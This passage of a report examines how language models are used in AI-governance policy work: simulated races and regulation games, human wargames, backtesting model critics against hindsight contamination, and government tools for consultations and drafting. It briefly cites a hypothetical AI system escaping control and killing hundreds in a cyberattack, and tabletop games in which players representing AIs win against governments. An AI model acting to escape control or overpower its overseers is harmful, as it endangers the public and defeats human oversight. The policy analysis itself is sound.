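The human experiment found no effect from raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9. A drafter who had used Gemini 3 Flash would have concluded that the increase makes companies noticeably safer. GPT-5-nano also showed no effect, but that doesn't make it a good stand-in for people, since it hardly raced at any level of risk. A mathematical version of the game, in which successful strategies spread, did worse than any of the models here. It predicts that Unsafe play drops from 98.0 per cent at a risk of 0.6 to 1.9 per cent at 0.9. Each figure in the table comes from only ten races, so the smaller differences may be noise.

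Telling a model how much its company's executive liked risk had a much larger effect. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured risk attitudes had almost no correlation with how they played (−0.015). Personas had a similarly strong effect in the environmental games.

### Regulators, developers and users

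The race has no regulator, but *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) adds one in a three-player game. A user decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules.

If the user trusts the product, an unsafe developer earns 4 points under a lenient regulator and 2.5 under a strict one. Making the product safe takes 0.5 points, so a safe developer earns 3.5 under either. Strict enforcement therefore makes safety the better choice. But even in the version where enforcement takes fewer points from the regulator, it takes 0.5 when everyone complies, so a regulator that cares only about its own score would then stop enforcing. A reward for catching unsafe developers doesn't solve this, because the regulator can't earn it when every developer complies.

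Buscemi and colleagues tested a possible solution, in which users know the regulator's reputation and trust the product only if that reputation is good. When the developer complies, a lenient regulator now earns nothing and a strict one earns 3.5 points. In one-round games, the change made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, but with Mistral Large, users stopped trusting and developers and regulators stopped complying.

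Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began by cooperating but did so less over time, while cooperation among Mistral's players dipped early and then recovered. Giving one player a personality, such as risk aversion in the user, made distrust and non-compliance the usual result for both models.

Running the game with GPT-4o and with Mistral leads to different answers about whether regulators should publish their enforcement records. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models may have absorbed real-world distrust of institutions from their training text. The game had no human players, so it can't show which model, if either, was closer to how people would behave.

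### Models that write the rules

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), models write the rules themselves. It is based on Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play. The models read one of four cases about AI governance. In each of five rounds, every model proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points and a tie earns 5.

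Ten open models played 120 rounds together. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds, Llama 2 won 16, Llama 3 won 1, and 30 had no clear winner. Models voted for themselves in 3 to 44 per cent of rounds in these mixed groups. In groups of five copies of one model, the rate reached 87 per cent for Llama 2. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of mixing models because the groups also differed in size. A model voting at random would pick itself twice as often among five proposals as among ten.

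Hota and Jokinen measured votes, alliances and types of argument, not whether the rules would work, so the winning rule may just have been the one whose text the models favored. The players also had only points at stake. The cases gave them no interests like the chips, companies and military that a government has to consider when it votes on a compute cap. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that the game leaves out much of the procedure and politics of real lawmaking.

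### The United States and China as a proof of concept

An open-source proof of concept from 2026 is closer to the invented US–China agreement. It simulates competition between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, each played by its own model. Each turn represents a year, in which a company takes up to two of seven actions, such as buying compute, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. Panels of three models check the moves, score the results and adjust the two countries' values, such as their tolerance for risk.

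The builders ran dozens of three-year games. A simulated breakthrough in alignment research encouraged openness, while partial nationalisation encouraged companies to gather resources. The builders call these observations preliminary and say more and longer runs are needed. The scoring also strongly affected play, as it did in the military crisis games. Companies bought more compute when resources counted for more in the score, and showed restraint when the panels' view of their conduct counted for more.

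The simulation has limits on compute, but the program enforces them, so no company can break them. Companies are also always truthful about their actions, and the seven actions available to them don't include signing an agreement or inspecting a rival. The simulation therefore can't test a treaty, although its builders list agreements with verifiable compliance as a possible extension.

No language-model simulation of a compute cap, a pause or a verification scheme appears to have been validated against human players or real events. Related work covers other questions. For example, *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses model-driven agents to study insurance and firms' adoption of AI.

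*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses equations to model a pause in which the United States and China agree to freeze AI at a certain level of ability. Their stocks of compute keep growing, so the time a country would need to reach the frozen frontier in secret could shrink each year. In one example, a country that is six months behind needs 12.0 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months once it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, both countries gain enough from the agreement to keep paying for monitoring until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The exact months depend on assumed values, but the analysis identifies growth in compute as a variable that a simulation with a fixed number of chips would miss.

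In *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) check simulated policy actors against the public record. They collected evidence on real AI policies, such as the 2022 US controls on chip exports, and had people label 679 cases. A model has to predict whether a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each one. Several model-driven actors sharing the work did not predict these effects better than a single model trained on the record. The main scores do not cover how each actor would respond, which a treaty simulation depends on.

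### What human exercises offer

People simulated AI races and agreements before language models did. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game with four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then determines the results.

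*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Cooperation was difficult and usually required governments to intervene. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down. In many games, players stole AI models or the secrets behind them. Cutting the supply of chips slowed progress but didn't stop it.

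The thefts show a gap in the invented agreement. A government that steals a finished model gains the model's abilities without a training run, so it would break neither the cap nor the registry rule. A simulation that let players only train, report, conceal or inspect could not show this gap.

At least 39 of the games included people with expertise in AI or its governance, which makes the moves more credible than those of novices. But the facilitators helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper, and a facilitator who expects agreements to fail may cause them to fail in the game. The facilitators completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so their findings are informed impressions of what tends to happen rather than measured rates.

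RAND, a US research institute, has used exercises to study why officials might choose one policy over another. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario from RAND's Day After AGI series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Participants, who advise the US president, first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claims to have reached it and wants government support.

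The participants' advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those most worried about falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The scenario fixed China's moves in advance, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would respond to an offer.

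In the AI Futures tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and AI systems. A participant in two games reports that the humans won easily in one, where a cautious and competent US government led an agreement to pause AI. The AIs won easily in the other, where China was the cautious and competent government. China had less compute and less influence to bargain with, and failed to win over even economic partners such as Brazil.

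The explanation is plausible, but two games are too few to establish it. The player in charge of the AIs draws their goals at random, so the AIs may have been more dangerous in the second game. That game also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. China might have done better by seeking a deal more aggressively from the start.

### Requirements for the compute-cap agreement

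A credible simulation of the invented agreement would need its chip-tracking program to let the number of chips grow. With 230,000 hidden chips, a run at three times the cap takes 300 days, so thirty days' notice of an inspection is a tenth of the run. If the hidden stock triples, the run takes 100 days and the notice is nearly a third of it, so the same rule would weaken from year to year as the stock grew.

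The players would need to be able to break the rules. Each government should be able to hide chips, mislead inspectors, steal a model, make a private offer or propose moves the designers left out. The inspectors must see only what real inspectors could. An umpire, preferably a person who knows the chip trade, would rule on unexpected moves and record the reasons.

Before taking part in a simulation, every model should pass an audit that uses questions with definite answers, such as how long a training run at three times the compute cap would take with a given number of chips, or whether inspectors may enter an unregistered site. The designers should then repeat the simulation with reworded rules and with neutral labels in place of "comply" and "violate".

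The simulation would also need to specify why the governments made the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible history in which an AI system escapes control and kills hundreds of people in a cyberattack, after which the two governments agree to restrict training runs. Governments in that position might comply for reasons that would not persuade them today. Drawing on the RAND and AI Futures exercises, the simulation could vary whether each government believes that AI is very dangerous and whether it believes that the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage. This gives four types of government and sixteen pairings. Comparing the pairings could show drafters whether, for example, a shorter notice period works only when Washington is the cautious side.

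The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in violations from 30 to 15 per cent, the designers would need about 120 runs under each notice period. With sixteen pairings, each pairing would get only seven or eight of those runs, which is enough to compare the notice periods overall but not to draw conclusions about any one pairing. Each additional model needs its own set of runs.

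*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) calls for reports on how developers build such simulations and how policymakers use them. For this agreement, a useful report would include the prompts, the failed audits and the results from every model tried. Otherwise, a drafter could publish only the results from the model that favoured the plan.

Comparing the models with human players is the hardest requirement to meet. Intelligence Rising's facilitators took almost four years to run 43 games, so nobody is likely to run 240 complete games with experts. Researchers could instead run a few full games to find moves that the models never make, and ask a hundred former officials to make single decisions, such as how to respond to an inspection request. The models should reproduce both the most common answer and the spread of answers. If 60 officials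 open the site and 40 stall, a model that opens it every time fails to reproduce the stalling that the inspection clause is meant to prevent.

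## Testing critics on past policies when the model knows the outcome

An experimenter can backtest a model critic by giving it the original text of an old policy, asking what will go wrong, and comparing its answer with what did go wrong. This comparison shows whether the predicted failure happened, which an expert's rating does not.

However, the model may already know what happened, and this knowledge can inflate its backtest results. This problem is called *hindsight contamination*, or look-ahead bias in economics. Most of the evidence on it comes from finance and forecasting, where outcomes are plentiful and easy to score.

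### How the answer gets in

A hypothetical law from 2017 requires companies to report every data breach within three days. It fails because companies report so many trivial incidents that the regulator can't find the serious ones. Years later, an experimenter shows the law to a critic, which predicts that it will fail for this reason.

The critic may have been perceptive, or its training text may have included the outcome. It need not have read about this law by name. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that an event influences much of what people write afterwards, so an article about the regulator's backlog could be enough. (Some models in the crisis simulations similarly seemed to replay history.)

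The training text may also contain the objection itself, if a commentator made it while legislators were debating the law. This can happen even when a policy has no outcome. SB 1047 never took effect, but Neil Chilson published his objection to the words "of comparable severity" in 2024, and a model that raises it today may be repeating him. A forum commenter had a similar suspicion about GiveWell's critics.

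A critic that can search the web may find pages written after the law failed, even if its training text doesn't mention the failure.

The experimenter's choice of cases can also contaminate the test. Someone assembling old policies will think first of famous failures, which also have the most text written about them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the choice of cases can even give away the answer. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 must answer a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, it must be no. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and 10 per cent in another, had this kind of flaw. Similarly, a critic that sees only failed policies can safely assume that something went wrong.

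### A critic that scores 28 out of 40

As a hypothetical example, suppose a critic reads 40 policies that failed. For each, it must either name one serious failure or judge the policy sound. It names the real failure in 28 cases.

| When the failure became public | Cases | Failure named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training cutoff | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| After the training cutoff | 15 | 4 | 27% |
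| Total | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The overall score of 70 per cent depends on the mix of cases. With 35 older cases and 5 newer ones, the same critic would score about 87 per cent. If the critic were equally good at both kinds of case, a gap this large in favour of the older ones would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The 27 per cent score on newer cases is therefore the better guide to how the critic would do on a new draft, but with only 15 such cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 52 per cent.

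Even in those 15 cases, some of the four successes could be repetitions of published objections. The failures became public after the cutoff, but people may have criticised the policies before it.

The split also doesn't show how much of the gap is due to contamination. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions that were all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period around their cutoff, and this knowledge becomes outdated. A critic may likewise do better on older policies because it knows more about the agencies and companies involved, which is a legitimate advantage. Zhang and Stadie prove that an experimenter cannot separate the effects of skill, recent knowledge and leaked outcomes using scores alone, however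 many questions they ask.

An experimenter can separate them with help from a second model whose training ended before any of the 40 failures became public. Suppose that it names 12 of the 25 older failures and 3 of the 15 newer ones:

1. The first critic's gap is 96 − 27 = 69 percentage points.
2. The second model's gap is 48 − 20 = 28 points. None of this can come from leaked outcomes, so the older cases must have been easier for some other reason.
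3. The remaining 41 points are the estimate of contamination.
4. Without contamination, the first critic would have named about 96 − 41 = 55 per cent of the older failures.

This comparison works only if, without knowledge of the outcomes, both models' performance would change by the same amount between older and newer cases. A much weaker second model may do poorly on every case, which makes its gap between older and newer cases too small and the estimate of contamination too large. Zhang and Stadie's estimate for one model rose in this way when they used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the second model.

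They also found that a little leakage goes a long way. Forecasting researchers often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, the score falls by a fraction

1 − (1 − w)²

Suppose that a critic with no knowledge of the outcome would have given a policy a 40 per cent chance of failing, and the policy failed. The critic's Brier score would be (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, where lower is better. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 per cent, the score drops to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would bring.

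A large raw gap does not prove leakage, either. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five recent models with such gaps, although their tests could have missed small effects. They did find a jump in GPT-5.5's scores at its December 2025 cutoff, which they read as a sign of contamination.

### Counting false alarms

All 40 policies failed, so the test can't penalise a critic that always predicts failure. The experimenter also needs policies that succeeded. Suppose the same critic, which correctly named 4 of 15 failures, reviews 15 successful policies with outcomes after the cutoff and predicts a serious failure for only 2 of them. But if one policy in five fails, then out of 100 policies the critic will correctly name about 5 failures and raise about 11 false alarms, so at least two in three of its alarms will be false.

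*Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how economists can use language models, shows that a high accuracy score can mislead. GPT-4o read short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and predicted whether each would pass. It was right 91.2 per cent of the time for the House and 92.5 per cent for the Senate. But only 7.4 per cent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 per cent the Senate, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 92.6 and 94.0 per cent of the time.

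### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "use only what people knew in 2017". The bills study tested this. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description and asked it to write the rest. It reproduced 344 descriptions word for word, which suggests that it had memorised them. When they told it to ignore all information from after the bill was introduced, it still reproduced 330.

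In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in various quarters would exceed 2.5 per cent. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0 per cent for quarters after it, but only 40 per cent for quarters after its real cutoff in October 2023. The last figure is rough because there have been few such quarters, but the instruction clearly didn't work. They add that a lower score would not have proved that the model was following the instruction, because a model that has memorized the answer can still imitate a poor forecaster.

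Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed just 48 per cent of the gap. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it removed 91 per cent, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33 per cent. Most AI governance questions are closer to politics and geopolitics than to business.

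Human forecasters had found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the models' gap came from leaked knowledge. But the forecasters had up-to-date news, while a model that followed the instruction would have had to forecast further ahead for the later questions, because the prompt gave the same date for both sets. The remaining gap may therefore overstate the leakage somewhat.

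Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it used its knowledge of the outcome. Over 98 per cent of the explanations that Li and colleagues checked contained no reference to events after the date in the prompt. Models trained to reason made slightly fewer such references than the others but had larger gaps. When Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4 per cent, it cited how rarely past wars had ended so soon. This may have been sound reasoning or a justification for an answer it already knew. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) includes a prompt asking a model to check confident, correct forecasts for clues such as the past tense in statements about the future. This check can catch obvious leaks but would miss one disguised as an argument from past wars.

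One example in the bills study, from earlier work by Sarkar and Vafa, is especially close to what a model critic does. Llama 2 read transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and listed the risks the companies faced. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases, although nobody had heard of the disease when the calls took place. An experimenter who scored those lists against what happened in 2020 would have overestimated the model's ability to foresee risks.

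Before trusting a result, experimenters can check whether the model has already learned the policy's outcome. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, estimate this for companies by asking a model about a company and a date without giving it any other information. For a policy, an experimenter could give only the title and year and ask how it turned out. A correct answer rules the policy out as a test case, but the policy may be unsuitable even after a wrong answer, since another prompt might elicit the outcome.

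*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a test in which a model forecasts interest rates twice from the same economic data. The first prompt gives the real date, such as May 2005, and the second gives a date years after the model's release. Both prompts forbid using information from after an earlier date, such as May 2002, except the data provided. If the model follows this instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match. None of the models tested passed. The method is harder to apply to policies because the date should also affect how a reader judges a law, for example by indicating which technologies existed.

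### Disguised policies

Experimenters can also hide the names, places and dates that would let a model recall the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that this often fails. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft after they removed the company names, numbers, locations and dates from transcripts of calls with investors. It also recognised a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen from generic remarks about production delays and sales, and gave the correct quarter and year.

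AI policies would be at least as hard to disguise. Even with a different title, SB 1047 would be recognizable from its thresholds for computing power and cost. Changing the thresholds would disguise the bill better, but might also remove the flaw that the critic is supposed to find. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) warns of this problem in financial texts, and the bills study notes that it isn't obvious what to mask in legislation. A low score on a disguised policy could therefore mean either that the critic lacks skill or that the disguise removed information it needed.

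### Models that stop at a given year

Training a model only on text from before a policy's outcome keeps it from learning that outcome. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including Ranke-4B, whose versions stop at dates between 1913 and 1946. Such training depends on accurate dates, because a misdated page can slip into the training text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a simple check, asking a model who won presidential elections after its cutoff. The version that stops in 1999 got none of five right, as expected if no later text leaked in.

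These models are very small. Those in the DatedGPT family have 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network), and Eliseev and Seleznev describe date-limited models in general as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. *Chronologic*, a benchmark from September 2026, reports that Talkie 1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on historical text, was the best at judging which passages were likely in a given period. But it scored only 22.6 on questions of knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model trained on modern text, scored 25.5, so much of Talkie's weakness on these questions probably comes from its size.

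A failed backtest of such a model would provide little evidence about the critics that drafters use. The model could serve as the second model in the calculation for the 40 cases, but it would be a weak comparison and so would exaggerate contamination.

### Search with a date limit

A critic that searches the web needs a limit on what it can find, and search engines offer date filters that can set one. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 forecasting questions, using each question's opening date as the limit. For 71 per cent of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and for 41 per cent it returned a page that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 per cent.

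Some pages had changed since publication, such as a database of missile tests that went online in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Others showed old articles beside links to current news, or carried a false date. An omission could also be a clue, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war. Paleka and colleagues describe a subtler leak through search rankings. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently ranked results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

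El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. With only clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50 per cent every time. With the pages that leaked major information, the score improved to 0.108. The same model both judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times, but the effect is large.

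A safer method is to let the critic search only copies of web pages saved at the time. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. For a policy backtest, the experimenter could instead assemble a fixed folder of documents from the period, such as the draft, its official impact assessment and the evidence available to its drafters. This takes time for each case, and someone who knows the outcome may unintentionally choose documents that point to it. It also doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

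### Policies decided after the cutoff

Cases from after the model's cutoff avoid most of these problems, provided the cutoff is accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. The model may have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the official cutoff and the test cases, or using the model's release date as the cutoff.

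Policies usually take years to fail, which makes this remedy hard to apply. Suppose a policy from late 2023 shows its main flaw in late 2026. To exclude both the outcome and the public debate about the policy, the experimenter needs a model whose training ended before late 2023, but drafters no longer use such models. A model from early 2026 would be more useful to test, but it may have been trained on two years of commentary. The experimenter can reduce this problem by collecting the objections published before the model's cutoff and counting separately any the critic raises that are not among them.

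AI governance has few policies old enough to have clear results, and the best known have been widely discussed. Measuring a success rate of 27 per cent to within 10 points either way would take roughly 75 cases. Older fields such as arms control and financial regulation have many more cases, but their famous failures are in every model's training text. Experimenters who use these fields should draw cases at random from a complete list, such as every rule that one agency issued in a given year, so that the sample also includes obscure policies and successful ones.

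Confidential documents are a better source. The bills study notes that unpublished papers cannot have entered the public text on which developers train models. A ministry or an AI company could test a critic on its own abandoned drafts and internal rules, if it has a record of what went wrong. The outcomes must also be confidential. The organisation should run the critic on its own machines or under terms that forbid the provider from training on the material, because otherwise the material could end up in a later model's training data and compromise future tests.

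### Predictions made now

The remaining option is to record the critic's predictions before anyone knows the outcome and score them later. An event that hasn't happened can't appear in training text or search results, so the critic can run on the newest model and search the whole web. Economists already do this with figures that governments publish regularly. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates models' estimates of economic indicators in real time, and the estimates can be checked soon afterward, when the figures are published.

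Governance outcomes arrive more slowly, but drafters can ask about early signs of failure. For the invented US–China agreement, they could ask a critic for the probability that either government misses the registry's first deadline, that inspectors are refused entry within a year, or that the parties amend the definition of a training run within two years. The drafters would date and store the answers, agree in advance on who will judge them, and score every prediction, including those of failures that never happen. They should also ask a few human experts the same questions, because a Brier score of 0.20 means little unless the drafters know how easy the questions were.

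Ten predictions about one agreement are weaker evidence of a critic's skill than ten about separate policies. Paleka and colleagues note that a single event, such as a presidential election, can decide many forecasts at once, so a critic that guesses the election correctly may look far better than it is. Several institutes could reduce this risk by pooling their predictions about different laws. Developers will probably have replaced the model by the time the results arrive, but if the institutes have kept the prompts and source documents, they can repeat the procedure on the next model with new questions and see whether its predictions are better.

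## How governments and research institutes use models in policy work

Governments hold the abandoned drafts and records of past failures needed to test a model critic fairly on past cases. But as of late 2026, most of the models they are known to use do clerical work, such as summarising documents, sorting public comments and writing first drafts. Only a few publicly documented tools criticise plans or play opponents. Most of these are in defence, where there may also be classified ones.

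### Sorting what the public wrote

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, in which people comment on a proposed policy. Analysts normally read a sample of the responses to list recurring themes, then mark which themes each response contains. The government's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult that does both steps, and officials approve the list of themes before the tool applies it. Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and wider access is planned to start in 2027, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*.

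Three evaluations compared Consult's marking with that of human reviewers. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers one on disability benefits. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for a review of the water industry. All three used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and the tool finds only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8.

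| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI, which also built the tool, concludes from the last row that Consult is at least as good as a human process. That conclusion is too strong, because all 125 reviewers, including the pairs whose agreement set the human baseline, started from Consult's answer and edited it. Two people who independently edit the same answer will usually end up further from each other than from the original. Reviewers left Consult's answer unchanged 73 per cent of the time. If two reviewers worked independently and never made the same change, they would agree with each other only 53 per cent of the time; the actual figure was 65 per cent. Consult could therefore score above the human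 baseline with mediocre answers, as long as reviewers rarely corrected them.

### Officials who see the answer first

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives a better idea of how much it matters whether reviewers see the tool's output. The department built the tool with the Alan Turing Institute and has used it on 200,000 responses. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 in blind tests on 11 questions, where people marked the themes without seeing its output. It was 0.93 in live pilots on seven other questions, where reviewers corrected its output.

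Nearly all of the difference was in precision, which rose from 0.71 in the blind tests to 0.96 in the live pilots, while recall rose from 0.90 to 0.93. People in the blind tests had not marked about 29 per cent of the themes that the tool assigned, whereas reviewers in the live pilots removed only about 4 per cent. The reviewers may have deferred to a box that was already ticked, or people in the blind tests may have overlooked themes that were really there. The questions also differed, so the gap suggests deference but doesn't prove it. A better test would give two groups of reviewers the same responses and show the tool's answers to only one group.

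Reviewers also work fast. The median check took 23 seconds in the Scottish evaluation and 19 in the one on benefits. For the water review, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If those 22 hours cover everyone's work, the experts averaged 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. The review team separately read stakeholders' responses in detail, which helps avoid losing an expert objection among thousands of short comments.

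Officials will probably check less in future. The UK government has said that officials will use Consult on major consultations without reading every response, although they will still review the themes. The Department for Transport treats a formal check of the marking as optional. It argues that staff time is better spent on the list of themes and on interpretation, because respondents choose to take part, so exact percentages mean little.

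That makes the list of themes very important. In the Scottish consultation, Consult used the label "Other", for points missing from the list, 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers later found that most of these points had been on Consult's long list before it was condensed, and wished they had trusted that list more. The transport tool lists rare themes separately as "golden insights", which should help, since a serious objection to a plan may come from only one person.

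Local councils in England have tried a similar tool, PlanAI. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the tool worked best with clear governance, well-structured data and professional oversight. All these tools organise objections that people have already made, so their scores are not evidence that a model can find new ones.

### Summaries, briefings and draft regulations

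StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund, which invested in the tool, says it speeds up tasks that used to take hours of manual research and drafting. In a 2025 survey with 2,706 usable responses, 90 per cent of regular users reported saving time, with an average saving of 1.6 hours a week per task.

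More than 20,000 British officials reported similar time savings in a three-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, estimating that they saved 26 minutes a day (Computing, *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*). But a trial with 1,000 staff at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity (Civil Service World, *Copilot*, 2025). Neither result shows whether the policies that officials worked on improved.

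The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reports that a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's top lawyer said "we don't need the perfect rule" and wanted one that was "good enough", according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. Faster drafting makes criticism more necessary, because an agency that produces more rules gives its reviewers more to read.

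### Tools that criticise a plan

The clearest official example of a model critic is the Submissions Checker at the UK Department for Business and Trade. A submission is a paper that asks a minister for a decision. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who found the checker "impressive" in how it challenged the clarity of arguments and their evidence. The adviser also valued it for preventing papers from being sent back for corrections, so it is used partly for quality control rather than to challenge the policy.

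Dennen and Chernbumroong give no figures for the checker. One user's satisfaction is much weaker evidence than GiveWell's trial, in which staff counted how many objections were worth investigating and how many were new. The department could collect the same figures by having officials label each objection as wrong, already known, or new and useful.

The US military's Thunderforge project uses AI agents to criticise war plans from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. US Indo-Pacific Command tested some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. An official there told Defense One (2025) that the command was using online AI tools in this way for the first time. The project was still at an early stage, and one exercise can't establish how often the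 flagged weaknesses are real.

### Simulated opponents in defence

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US government, announced its GenWar Lab in October 2025. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) says the lab uses language models to support wargames and tabletop exercises. Military Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) reports that language models can act as staff advisers or enemy leaders, and that players can query the simulations that work out the results of their moves. Connecting a language model to a separate physical simulation makes sense because the language model then doesn't have to guess whether a missile would reach its target.

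Other defence institutions use models for different parts of a wargame. A few seminars at the US Army War College used them to speed up adjudication, the umpire's job of deciding what happens after each move (War Room, 2026). In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling explore combining models with wargames at the German armed forces' planning office, partly because there is a shortage of subject experts to help develop and run games.

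Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls AI-enabled wargaming "a very small part" of all wargaming and describes the experiments as fragmented and collecting too little data to learn from. Scale AI sells AI systems to the US military and has an interest in urging it to do more AI-enabled wargaming, but other accounts also suggest that the practice is at an early stage. Wolfe, who reported on the Arctic exercise with a simulated Russia, notes that AI has received far less attention as an adversary than as a decision aid.

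The Futures Lab at CSIS, a Washington think tank, mainly studies how models behave when asked for foreign policy advice. Its director, Benjamin Jensen, says in WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* that putting such advice into practice is still at an early stage. The lab's benchmarks help officials choose and adjust a model, but they don't show that governments already rely on models to predict what their rivals will do.

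### Confidential drafts and a record of who decided

A government that pastes a draft treaty into a public chatbot could expose its negotiating position. The UK Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT by the time the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Redbox*, its record of the tool of the same name. The Incubator for AI built the tool so that officials could use commercial models on documents up to the level of Official Sensitive. StateChat went through a year-long security process before the US State Department could use it for sensitive but unclassified material.

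These limits exclude some of the facts a critic would most need. An American official working on the invented US–China agreement could give StateChat the three articles, but not a classified estimate of how many chips China has hidden. APL has been building classified versions of its wargaming tools for work at that level, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025).

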